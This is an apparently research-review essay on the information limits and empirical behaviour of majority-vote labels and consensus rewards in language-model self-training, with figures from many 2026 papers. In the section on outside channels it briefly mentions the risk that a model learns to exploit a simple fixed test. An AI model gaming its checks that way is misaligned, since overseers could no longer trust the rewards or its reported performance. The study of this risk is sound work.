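Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and gives its favourite answer to each question in 90 percent of rollouts. The favourite is right on 80 percent of the questions. On the other 20 percent the model has a misconception, but its votes split the same way. Knowing q reveals the favourite and nothing else that bears on the right answer, so if yes and no are equally likely beforehand, the ceiling is 0.278 bits. One vote supplies 0.173 bits and five votes supply 0.269. Any number of further votes adds less than 0.01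 bits in total.

With many rollouts, the majority label is the model's most likely answer, so it also carries 0.278 bits and is not the cause of this loss. In the earlier example of a tempting mistake, the label does cause the loss, because q reveals the right answer completely and the label reveals almost nothing. Information can therefore be lost between the truth and the model, or between the votes and the label. Only the second kind of loss is a reason to replace the majority label with a more informative signal.

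### From missing bits to wrong answers

The number of candidate answers also limits how much the label can convey. A label with K possible values carries at most log₂ K bits, which is 1 bit for a yes-or-no question and 2 bits for four candidates. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a label for one of its questions carries at most 9.97 bits, even if it is computed from a thousand long rollouts.

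Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, converts missing information into a minimum error rate. Suppose someone guesses A from the votes and is wrong with probability e. To remove the remaining uncertainty about A, one could first ask whether the guess was wrong. The answer is worth at most h(e) bits, where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. If the guess was wrong, picking out the right answer from the other K − 1 takes at most log₂(K − 1) more bits. Therefore

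H(A|N) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1).

Suppose that all thousand possible AIME answers are equally likely beforehand and that the model's answer distribution carries 5 bits of information about the right one. At least 4.97 bits of uncertainty then remain. By Fano's inequality, any rule for choosing an answer from the votes has an error rate of at least 40 percent.

In the example of the model with misconceptions, the inequality requires h(e) to be at least 0.722, so the error rate e is at least 20 percent. The model's most likely answer is wrong on exactly 20 percent of questions, so majority voting over many rollouts achieves this minimum. In other cases, majority voting has a higher error rate than the lower bound.

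### Bias and sampling error

Wang, Wang and colleagues separate two reasons why a label can be wrong. The model's most probable answer may itself be wrong, which they call population-majority bias. Or the sample may happen to favour some other answer, which they call finite-rollout variation. Let B be 1 if the most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the probability that the sampled majority differs from the most probable answer. If there are only two possible answers, the label is wrong with probability

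U = B + (1 − 2B)V.

Only sampling error can make the label wrong when B is 0 or right when B is 1.

More rollouts reduce V, which by the bound given earlier is at most exp(−2mγ²) for m rollouts. In the table, γ, the distance of the model's accuracy from one half, is 0.1, so the model is right either 60 or 40 percent of the time. The bound is loose, so the table also gives the actual error rates, assuming a coin toss breaks ties.

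| Rollouts | Bound on V | Label wrong at accuracy 0.6 | Label wrong at accuracy 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.53 | 13% | 87% |
| 64 | 0.28 | 5% | 95% |
| 500 | 0.00005 | 0.0003% | 99.9997% |

Extra rollouts make the majority label more likely to be right on questions where the model's most likely answer is correct, and more likely to be wrong on the others. As rollouts increase, the label's average error rate over many questions approaches the share of questions with B = 1. Suppose the model's accuracy is 0.4 on 70 percent of the questions and 0.6 on the rest. Going from 32 rollouts to 500 then raises the share of wrong labels from 65 to 70 percent.

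The proof covers only two possible answers. With more, V depends on how far the most probable answer leads the runner-up, as in Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's bound. If the most probable answer is wrong, drawing more samples will not correct it.

The experiments of Wang, Wang and colleagues fit this account. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on AMC, another mathematics competition, with 16, 32 and 64 rollouts per question, more rollouts gave steadier labels and steadier gains in accuracy. They also trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025. At the start, only 0.8 percent of its attempts were correct. Almost all of its majority labels were wrong. During training, the average majority share rose towards 100 percent while accuracy fell to zero.

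Accuracy had little room to fall in that run, so the growing agreement on wrong answers is more informative. Wang, Wang and colleagues propose a method that updates more cautiously when the vote is close. It also collapsed on this benchmark, both with this model and with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which started at 0.3 percent accuracy. This is expected, because close votes are a sign of sampling error and the problem here was bias.

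*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) reports a similar effect in a chart-reading model trained on the majority answer from eight of its own samples. On scatter plots, where the majority was already wrong, the model favored the wrong answer more strongly after training, although the size of the effect varied with the experimental setup.

### Why the votes cannot reveal the bias

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if different values of it would produce different distributions of data. B is not identifiable from the votes. Suppose a model answers 16 in 90 percent of rollouts and 30 in the other 10 percent. B is 0 if the right answer is 16 and 1 if it is 30. Every possible set of votes has the same probability in both cases, so no statistical test can tell them apart, however many rollouts it uses.

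Knowing how the model tends to err would help, but that knowledge has to come from questions with known answers. Even a small answer key is enough to estimate the average error rate roughly. If the majority label is wrong on 20 of 100 randomly chosen questions, the error rate over the whole set is probably between about 12 and 28 percent. But the check does not show which of the remaining questions have wrong labels, and a training algorithm would need to know that to correct the rewards.

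### When the model trains on its own output

The last link of the chain is the updated model, which then produces the rollouts for the next update. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, prove that such a loop cannot gain information about its target if nothing enters from outside. Let W_t be the model after t rounds, D_t the data it generates, and X the capability it is supposed to acquire. X has to be uncertain, for the same reason that A does. They make two assumptions: neither the generation of data nor the training uses any signal about X except W_t, and the random numbers involved are independent of X. The data then tell someone who has W_t nothing more about X. Since the new model depends only on W_t, D_t and random numbers,

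I(X; W_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; W_t, D_t) = I(X; W_t).

The argument does not depend on how the model generates data or how it trains, so under these assumptions it covers every consensus reward.

Two papers had already given the same inequality before September 2026. Zenil (2026) gave it in January, in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, and Li, Sun and Deng (2026) gave it in May, in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*. Both proofs assume that each new model depends only on the old model's output. Wang, Li and colleagues allow training to start from the old model's weights, as it does in TTRL and most other methods.

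The inequality does not predict a decline, because it allows the information to stay constant. It also applies to information rather than accuracy. A model can contain information that its answers don't use, so accuracy can still rise in a closed loop.

Wang, Li and colleagues also report a training run of 15 rounds, in which one model wrote questions and another, Qwen3-4B-Base, learned to answer them. They tested it on 500 held-out problems, with eight samples per problem:

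| Round | Average accuracy | At least one of eight samples right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% |

Accuracy peaked at round 4. The paper dates the decline from round 9, but its figures show that accuracy had already fallen almost five points by round 8. The values in the last column also fell, so by the end the model could no longer find some solutions that it used to find at least occasionally.

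This run can't demonstrate the theorem, whose main assumption is that the loop receives no outside information. According to the paper's appendix, the loop scored answers against the true answers instead of majority labels, so outside information was available in every round. Accuracy fell anyway, so something other than a lack of new information must explain at least part of the decline.

A better comparison is R-Zero, a published method that labels its own questions by majority vote. Wang, Li and colleagues ran it for 15 rounds too, and its accuracy fell from 48.7 percent at round 9 to 44.3 percent at round 15. The theorem does not limit accuracy directly, so it is compatible with this decline and would also have been compatible with a further rise.

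### Zenil's argument against self-improvement

Zenil draws a much broader conclusion from the same inequality. He argues that if an AI system is to improve itself without limit, the share of outside data in its training must eventually approach zero. The system would then learn only from its own outputs, which would lose variety, and its picture of the world would drift from the truth. He concludes that artificial general intelligence is not near without a different approach, one that searches for programs that explain the data.

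Variety is lost when each new model exactly reproduces the vote shares in a batch of 32 rollouts from the previous model. An answer with a probability of 1 percent has a 72 percent chance of not appearing in the batch, and once it is missing, it cannot return. The shares of the other answers drift at random from round to round until one answer has every vote. Each answer's chance of being that one equals its starting share.

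Suppose that such a loop starts with a model that favours the right one of two answers by 60 to 40. With probability 0.6 it ends with a model that is always right, and with probability 0.4 it ends with one that is always wrong. An observer who knew only that the first model favoured the right answer by 60 to 40 could have identified that answer from the model's answer distribution. This would have provided one bit of information if the two answers were equally likely beforehand. The final model's answer provides 0.029 bits, the same as a single vote from the first model.

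But a model can lose variety without losing information about the right answer. If the loop instead trained the model towards the majority label of a very large batch, the model would also end up giving one answer every time, but that answer would almost certainly be right and would keep nearly the whole bit of information. Zenil's proof concerns models that imitate samples of their own output, whereas a majority reward trains the model towards the most common answer.

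Zenil's proposed alternative is also subject to the data processing inequality, contrary to the paper's abstract. It searches for short programs that could have generated the data, which is still a computation on the data. It also assumes that simple explanations are more probable. If that assumption is true, it can lead to better conclusions, but the search has no access to whatever produced the data beyond the data itself.

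### Outside channels

The main objection to Zenil's conclusion is that training need not be closed. Li and colleagues extend the inequality to a loop that also receives an outside signal S:

I(X; W_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; W_t) + I(X; S | W_t).

The last term is the information S provides about the target beyond what the model already has. The paper's examples of signals that can provide this information include proof checkers, tests that run a program, and judges that stay fixed while the model changes. A judge trained on its own verdicts does not qualify. In one of the paper's experiments, a judge model had to infer the standards for each response without help and was then trained repeatedly on its own judgments. It accepted fewer and fewer of the same responses, until it rejected nearly all of them.

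Zenil grants that a verifier can support self-improvement in a formal setting such as a board game, but objects that open-ended domains have no perfect verifier. He argues that a learned verifier would deteriorate along with the model, and that the model would learn to exploit a simple fixed test. Both are real risks, but the inequality requires only that the signal contain some information about the target that the model lacks. A verifier that makes mistakes can meet that condition. Rad and colleagues' theory shows that training on its rewards can still move the model toward right answers as long as J, the reward rate of right rollouts minus that of wrong ones, is positive.

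Zenil also extends his argument to groups of models that learn from one another. The group as a whole is a closed loop, but each model can still gain information from the others.

The questions TTRL trains on are also an outside channel, because people wrote them and a question can reveal part of its answer. Multiple-choice options narrow the candidates to a few, and "Show that a four-by-four grid contains 30 squares" states the answer. The closed-loop theorem therefore applies to TTRL only if we take the questions as given.

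Taking the questions as given raises a difficulty, because a mathematical question determines its answer. Someone with unlimited time and computing power could work out the answer from the question alone, so an answer key would give them zero bits of information, and so would the votes. The difference between a verifier and a consensus reward matters only to observers who cannot do the whole calculation, which includes every real model and person.

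Computation can help such observers, as decryption does in the earlier example of the encrypted text. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of how much an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, and argues that computation can create information in this sense. A short program that counts the squares would help a model that tends to miscount them, even though the question already determines the count. Reasoning for longer might also help. The votes can't reveal more than the model's answer distribution contains, but a better way of working on the question changes that distribution, and the ceiling I(A;q) changes with it.

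## How well do a language model's vote shares track correctness?

How much the vote share adds to the majority label depends on how often a model's majority is right at each level of agreement, and measuring this requires known answers. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that large majorities are usually right more often than small ones. On hard questions, though, the difference can be small, and a nearly unanimous answer can be wrong about half the time.

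### Calibration and discrimination

*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) defines calibration for vote shares. For example, if four options got shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the shares are calibrated if, across all questions with those shares, the first option is right 60 percent of the time, the second 20 percent, and the others 10 percent each.

Vote shares would not be calibrated even if the votes were independent and equally accurate. In Condorcet's model, 101 votes that are each 60 percent likely to be right give a majority share of around 60 percent, but the majority is right 98 percent of the time. A shared misconception has the opposite effect, producing a high share for a wrong answer. Real models' vote shares understate accuracy in some cases and overstate it in others. In Zuo and colleagues' figures for AIME 2024, the accuracy of the majority labels was more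 than twice the average majority share. For GPT-4.1 on AIME questions, the average share was 46 percent, but 17 percent of the labels were right.

The GPT-4.1 figures come from *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), which uses 265,000 samples that 53 graduate students collected for a course. The students ran three sizes of GPT-4.1 on AIME and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option, graduate-level science questions, and drew 50 samples per question.

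Poor calibration does not destroy information. Someone who knew that 95 percent majorities were right 60 percent of the time could use 60 percent as their confidence instead. How informative the share is depends more on how well it separates right labels from wrong ones. A common measure of this is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right label has a larger share than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect separation.

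*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calculated it from Ding's data. The last two columns below cover only runs whose prompt did not ask for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Benchmark | AUROC of the majority's share | One sample is right | Label is right, top fifth by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | AIME | 0.74 | 12% | 42% |
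| GPT-4.1 mini | AIME | 0.85 | 26% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | AIME | 0.82 | 16% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPQA | 0.61 | 47% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPQA | 0.68 | 49% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | GPQA | 0.62 | 39% | 55% |

The vote share is a more useful sign of correctness on AIME than on GPQA for all three models. Guesses rarely agree when there are a thousand possible answers, as on AIME, but agreement on a wrong answer is much more likely with GPQA's four options.

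Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the rest of the distribution helps. They replaced the majority's share with the probability that two random samples agree, which depends on every answer's share. Over all the data, the AUROC was 0.769 with this probability and 0.770 with the majority's share. The probability is only one way to summarize the minority votes, and it ignores which answers they were for, but the result suggests that the majority's share already contains most of the information that agreement provides about the label's reliability.

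### Near-unanimous errors on science questions

GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80 percent of samples on 77 percent of its GPQA results, and 48 percent of those majority answers were wrong. Ding's figures imply that smaller majorities were right about 35 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the large ones. Knowing whether a label came from a large or a smaller majority therefore gives only about 0.02 bits of information about whether it is right. When GPT-4.1 mini was prompted to reason step by step, its large majorities were right 72 percent of the time and its smaller ones about 38 percent, so knowing the majority's size gives about 0.08 bits.

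The larger model's samples agreed with each other more often than the mini model's, but its labels were no more accurate. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with recorded model versions. Both models' labels were right 48 percent of the time, but the average share was 0.89 for GPT-4.1 and 0.82 for the mini model. A small test of Anthropic's models, with ten samples per question, gave a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7 had an average share of 0.94 and was right on 58 percent of the questions, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 63 percent. Opus's large majorities were wrong 36 percent of the time, and Sonnet's were wrong 20 percent of the time.

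Some of the agreement comes from the order of the options, not their content. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's labels fell from 50 to 29 percent, and the model chose option D too rarely regardless of its content. The sample was small and the intervals overlap. Some GPQA answer keys may also be wrong, in which case a few of the answers counted as confident errors are correct.

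*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) drew 64 samples per GPQA question from two small models. On the questions where the samples agreed most, the majority label was right 52.5 percent of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6 percent for Llama-3-8B. Llama's majority label was right less often on these questions than on the ones with the least agreement.

Bahuguna's main finding is that voting lowered accuracy on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen and 65.7 percent for Llama. These percentages largely reflect how often the most popular answer is wrong, since more votes usually lower accuracy in those cases. Averaged over all the questions, voting still raised accuracy from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama.

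### What a certificate certifies

The evidence is more favourable on ordinary mathematics problems. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) describes calibration as a built-in advantage of majority voting, based on tests with short-answer questions from MATH and TriviaQA.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan found that the vote also reflects difficulty. They divide the squared gap between the top two answer probabilities by the variance of that gap across single samples, which gives

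δ²/(p₁ + p₂ − δ²),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities and δ is their difference. If we use vote shares as estimates, the 14–11–5–2 vote on the grid question gives 0.011, while a 31–1 vote gives 7.3. On MATH-500, this ratio was lower on the problems that the benchmark rates as harder, although the model never saw those ratings.

One procedure uses the votes to decide when to stop sampling. After each new sample, it tests whether the leading answer is ahead of the runner-up and of all the remaining answers combined, and it stops when both tests succeed. This limits the chance that the leader is not the model's most probable answer to a level chosen beforehand, even though the number of samples is not fixed in advance.

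Such a certificate accounts for sampling error but not bias, so a wrong answer can quickly receive one. Agreement is still a sensible reason to stop sampling early. In a simulation on the GPT-4.1 data, Ding found that stopping once the samples agreed took 19.8 samples on average instead of 50, with the same error rate.

The most probable answer also depends on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of 50-sample runs in which GPT-4.1 mini answered the same question, with a different student's prompt in each run. The most common answer differed between the two runs on 40 percent of the GPQA questions and 82 percent of the AIME questions. On GPQA, even when at least 98 percent of the samples in one run agreed, the other run's most common answer was different 17 percent of the time.

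### How often wrong answers coincide

Majority voting works best when errors scatter. To measure how far they do, Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, uses the probability that two wrong samples, drawn at random from the same question, give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, this is

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

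In the grid example, the wrong answers have 11, 5 and 2 votes, so C is 132/306, or 0.43.

GPT-4.1 does not reason at length before it answers, as many newer models do. Qwen3 can run with or without such reasoning on the same weights, which allowed Althoubi to isolate its effect. With eight samples per question, the averages for Qwen3-32B were as follows:

| Benchmark | C without reasoning | C with reasoning |
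|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The model's wrong answers matched each other more often when it used reasoning on all five benchmarks, and the same was true of the 8-billion-parameter model. Reasoning also makes a model more accurate, so it gets a different set of questions wrong. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions that each model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning, and the increase remained in all nine cases with enough data.

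Voting was no less useful overall with reasoning, even though the errors were more concentrated. Averaged over the benchmarks, fewer than half the samples were right on 37 percent of questions without reasoning and 14 percent with it. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples corrected about a quarter of the remaining errors both with and without reasoning. A reasoning model's majority is therefore wrong less often, but its errors may be harder to recognize from the vote.

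In the extreme case, every sample gives the same wrong answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that these errors become no rarer, and sometimes more common, as models grow larger. According to Althoubi's summary of that study, a detector based on disagreement among samples had an AUROC of 0.46 for these errors and 0.88 for others.

### Pooling different models

Different models might not share the same misconceptions, so agreement among them could be a better guide to correctness than agreement among one model's answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tests this. Qwen3-235B generated 12 candidate answers per question, and Liu compared the majority vote among those answers with a vote among several models that had each solved the question separately. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, the vote among models was right 56.7 percent of the time and Qwen's majority 36.7 percent. On GPQA, the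 difference was only 2.6 points and could have been due to chance.

The other models learned from different training data or in different ways, so each is a further channel from truth to votes. Errors that all the models share limit the gain. Four models agreed on the same wrong answer on 0.4 percent of MATH-500 questions, 3 percent of GPQA questions and 14 percent of MMLU-Pro questions, which have up to ten options each. The absolute accuracies deserve some caution because Qwen3-235B's majority was right on only 33.3 percent of GPQA, less than Bahuguna measured for a model with 7 billion parameters.

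Ding found that models from different companies also share errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of 46 GPQA questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those 15 (67 percent). Given how often each model chose each letter, they would be expected to match about 31 percent of the time by chance.

Numerical estimates may be easier to pool, since errors in opposite directions cancel. In *Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026), three models estimated weights and prices from images. The median of the three beat 68 percent of individual guesses on average. Sampling each model repeatedly at higher temperatures, which make its output more random, gave no significant benefit. A workshop paper listed by the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, 2026) reports a similar result for forecasts. Scoring a model's forecasts against a suitable average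 of other models' forecasts agreed closely with scoring them against actual outcomes, although simple means and medians could do poorly.

### Five voting rules without an answer key

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) studies voting in areas where no program can check the answer. The team presented it at the ICML machine-learning conference in July 2026 under the title *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*.

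They used yes-or-no or true-or-false questions of four kinds: 35 expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and 100 questions each from BoolQ (facts), Com2Sense (whether an everyday scenario makes sense) and Predict-the-Future (forecasts). Five open models answered each question 25 times at each of two temperatures. The researchers then compared a single sample with five rules:

- take the majority label
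- take the answer given with the highest stated confidence
- weight each vote by its stated confidence
- weight each vote by how popular the model predicts the answer will be
- take the "surprisingly popular" answer, explained below

No rule was consistently better than a single sample. The table gives the percentage accuracy of one sample, then of the majority label, at the higher temperature.

| Model | HLE | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Predict-the-Future |
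|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.3 → 28.7 | 61.1 → 61.0 | not reported | 52.6 → 53.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.1 → 11.7 | 74.0 → 79.9 | 62.5 → 38.9 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.7 → 8.7 | 80.1 → 80.0 | 65.0 → 41.2 | 49.3 → 45.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.2 → 25.1 | 74.8 → 77.0 | 51.7 → 28.3 | 49.8 → 50.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.4 → 20.2 | 69.9 → 69.9 | 75.6 → 77.1 | 51.8 → 52.1 |

With 100 questions, each majority figure is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the experiment could not have detected a small benefit. A large benefit was unlikely because the samples hardly varied. Changing the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 altered the majority label in only 2.9 percent of cases. When nearly all the samples agree, a vote gives almost the same result as a single sample.

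The drops in accuracy on Com2Sense are harder to explain. Voting can lower accuracy that much only if many votes are close. For GPT-OSS-20B, even if every correct majority were unanimous, the wrong majorities would have to include an average of 39 percent correct votes. With votes that close, the winner should often change between batches, yet changing the temperature altered only 1.5 percent of the Com2Sense labels. A fault in processing the responses could plausibly explain the drops instead. The program discarded any response in which it found neither option, and it counted a tie as "false".

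The researchers tested whether models share habits that don't depend on knowledge by showing them a string of random characters and asking them to choose A, B, C or D. At both temperatures, several pairs of models tended to choose the same letter. So some models do share such habits, but the test doesn't measure how much these habits contribute to errors on real questions.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that when errors are correlated, no rule based only on agreement, confidence or predicted popularity can reliably make answers more truthful. Correlation alone does not imply this, as their HLE results show. On those questions, the five models' majority labels were right 19 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The opposite answer would have been right 81 percent of the time on average, and 91 percent of the time for GPT-OSS-120B. If yes and no were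 equally common and the model erred equally often on both, GPT-OSS-120B's label would carry 0.57 bits of information about the right answer. Under the same assumptions, its label on BoolQ, which was right 80 percent of the time, would carry 0.28 bits.

So the votes on HLE may be highly informative even though the majority is usually wrong, which is the same direction problem that arose with the majority reward. This is probably because HLE excluded questions that leading models of the time could already answer, so a yes-or-no question was more likely to be included if it misled them. Someone who knew this could improve accuracy by reversing the votes. But that knowledge comes from comparing earlier models' answers with an answer key, and the same reversal on BoolQ would reduce accuracy from 80 percent to 20 percent.

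### The surprisingly popular answer

Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy argued in *Nature* in 2017 that votes alone cannot always identify the correct answer. Suppose 80 percent of a crowd answers yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80 percent also answers yes when asked about Harrisburg. The votes are the same, but only Harrisburg is the capital. Their method therefore also asks each person to predict how the others will vote, and selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

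Denisov-Blanch and colleagues work through the Philadelphia question. The 80 percent who vote yes expect 95 percent of people to agree with them, while the 20 percent who correctly vote no expect 80 percent to vote yes. The average prediction for yes is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80, or 92 percent, but only 80 percent vote yes. "No" is therefore more popular than predicted, so the method selects it.

A simple example shows why this works. Suppose everyone knows that 100 percent of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 80 percent would if it were not. Someone who is 75 percent sure that it is the capital predicts a yes vote of 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 80 = 95 percent. Someone who knows that it is not predicts 80 percent. Every prediction is a weighted average of 100 and 80, so the average prediction exceeds 80 percent as long as anyone is unsure. An actual yes vote of 80 percent is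 therefore below the average prediction, which shows that Philadelphia is not the capital.

The predictions provide information about how the vote would depend on the truth, which the votes alone do not. The researcher does not need to know this relationship beforehand, but the respondents do. Some of them must also know the right answer and expect others to miss it.

Repeated samples from one model don't obviously include such an informed minority. They all come from the same weights, so a rollout that answers no may differ from the others only in its random numbers. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models predicted the vote much better than they judged the truth, and that the gap between predicted and actual votes pointed towards the right answer on some datasets and away from it on others. Their prompt may have added to the problem by asking what percentage of "language models"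 would say yes. When the votes come from a single model, the gap could reflect how that model differs from others.

Compared with a single sample, the method changed individual models' accuracy by between −5 and +4 points on HLE and between −1 and +6 on BoolQ. These results show neither the large gains on HLE nor the harm on BoolQ that an appendix describes.

### Evidence outside the counts

Vote counts omit the reasoning and the token probabilities, which might help identify a correct minority answer. Token probabilities have so far helped little. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote. Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5 percent of the time. For Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the final answer was a sign of correctness with reasoning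 turned off but a sign of error with it turned on.

Bahuguna's measurements help explain this. When a rollout of Qwen2.5-7B disagreed with the majority, the option it chose was typically hundreds of millions of times more probable than the next best option at the point where the model wrote the letter. By then, the reasoning had already settled the answer, so the probability could carry little information about whether the reasoning was sound. Across all questions, correct samples had somewhat larger margins over the next best option than wrong ones, but this did not hold among samples for the same question, which are the only ones that compete in a vote.

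A score can have a high AUROC over all questions merely because it is higher on easy ones, so *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) measures the AUROC within each question and averages the results. The paper's own score, based on how consistently part of a rollout's reasoning leads to the same answer, typically reached about 0.7 on this stricter measure. It did better than the other scores in 15 of 20 tests, so the reasoning seems to contain evidence that the vote counts omit.

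*Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that a second model can also expose a faulty inference without knowing the answer, by asking how one step follows from another. This questioning is less useful for errors that take expert knowledge to notice, and it adds nothing if the second model accepts any confident reply.

Another approach is to train a program to combine the answers. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026), the best of several such programs was right on 68.2 percent of a small set of GSM8K problems, compared with 57.8 percent for a majority vote among models and 62.5 percent for the best single model. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, it scored 50.1 percent, compared with 42.3 percent for the majority vote. A trained program can choose a minority answer when it has learned which patterns of votes and responses tend to mislead.

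A combination of confidence signals fitted to one set of questions may work only on similar questions. Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals to MATH-500, where the answers were known, and then applied it to the other four benchmarks, where it did no better than a plain majority vote.

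## Why can training on majority labels still raise accuracy?

Someone who already knows how often a model gives each answer to a question learns nothing more about which answer is right by seeing its votes. Yet training on the majority label usually raises the model's accuracy. This is possible because accuracy measures how often a single rollout is right. A single rollout conveys only part of the information in the model's answer distribution, and training can make it convey more.

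When Zuo and colleagues introduced TTRL in April 2025, they trained six models on the unlabelled questions from four benchmarks, one benchmark at a time, and tested each model on the same questions it had trained on. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 24 cases. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GPQA, where accuracy fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent. The same model improved from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024 and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500, where its learning curve stayed close to that of a copy trained on the same questions with the answer key.

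In 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues reported less uniform results. They ran TTRL on five instruction-tuned models, which developers had already trained to follow requests and format their answers. They trained each model for a fixed number of steps and recorded its accuracy at the end, so gains that were later lost do not count. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA | MMLU-Pro (mathematics) |
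|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.9 → 3.3 | 0.8 → collapse | 22.0 → 33.6 | 50.7 → 62.3 | 24.1 → 23.5 | 39.5 → 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.9 → 16.7 | 2.4 → 3.3 | 34.3 → 44.8 | 63.5 → 70.9 | 29.6 → 28.8 | 53.6 → 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.2 → 20.0 | 6.1 → 17.4 | 43.1 → 52.7 | 74.0 → 79.5 | 34.3 → 36.9 | 72.4 → 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 11.1 → 19.1 | 8.0 → 15.2 | 46.8 → 53.7 | 73.2 → 77.9 | 25.8 → 28.4 | 55.2 → 65.9 |
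| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.4 → 13.3 | 0.3 → collapse | 18.5 → 29.9 | 40.3 → 57.4 | 26.4 → 27.9 | 43.5 → collapse |

Accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 runs and fell in four, and the other three collapsed before the end. It rose in 18 of 20 runs on the four benchmarks with open answers, but in only five of ten on the two multiple-choice benchmarks. One of the multiple-choice benchmarks consists of mathematics questions, so the subject probably matters less than the small number of options, which makes wrong answers more likely to coincide. The smallest model ended at 10.9 percent on MMLU-Pro, about what it would score by choosing the same option out of ten every time.

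### One rollout and many votes

Suppose a question has seven candidate answers, and the model gives the right one in 40 percent of rollouts and each of the six wrong ones in 10 percent. The majority label is right about 97 percent of the time with 32 rollouts and 99.9 percent with 64. If training makes the model give the majority answer every time, its accuracy on this question rises from 40 to nearly 100 percent.

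This is consistent with the data processing inequality. If all seven answers are equally likely beforehand and the model always favours the right one in this way, its answer distribution identifies the right answer and so carries log₂ 7, or 2.81, bits of information about it. A single rollout carries only 0.29 bits before training and nearly all 2.81 afterwards, which is still no more than the distribution carried from the start.

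*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* derives how the majority answer gains probability. It considers training that maximizes the majority reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the current model. If the majority answer has probability p, the best possible update changes it to

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If that factor is 2, an answer with a probability of 40 percent rises to 57 percent after one update, 96 percent after five and 99.9 percent after ten. The paper calls this sharpening. In the limit, only rollouts that reach the majority answer remain, in their original proportions, so the ratio of sound derivations to those that reached the same answer by luck does not improve.

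The paper's theorem states that p converges to 1 at a geometric rate if the majority label never changes and every update raises p. Those assumptions are not quite sufficient, because real updates go only part of the way and could become so small that p stalls below 1. But Wang, Wang and colleagues' results suggest that p often does reach 1. Each AIME competition has 30 questions, and each score averages 32 rollouts per question. Five of the eight AIME scores after training, and none of those before, are whole multiples of one thirtieth, such as 16.7 percent for five questions out of 30. Such scores would result if the model gave the same answer to each question all 32 times.

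If the labels never change, accuracy after full sharpening equals the share of questions whose label is right. Training then helps whenever the majority vote is more accurate than a single rollout, even if many labels are wrong. Suppose the model has 40 percent accuracy on the half of the questions whose labels are right and 10 percent on the other half. Full sharpening gains 60 points on the first half and loses 10 on the second, so average accuracy rises from 25 to 50 percent. On AIME 2024, the single-rollout accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent, and reaching the initial label accuracy of 37 percent would account for most of that rise.

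### What lucky hits contribute

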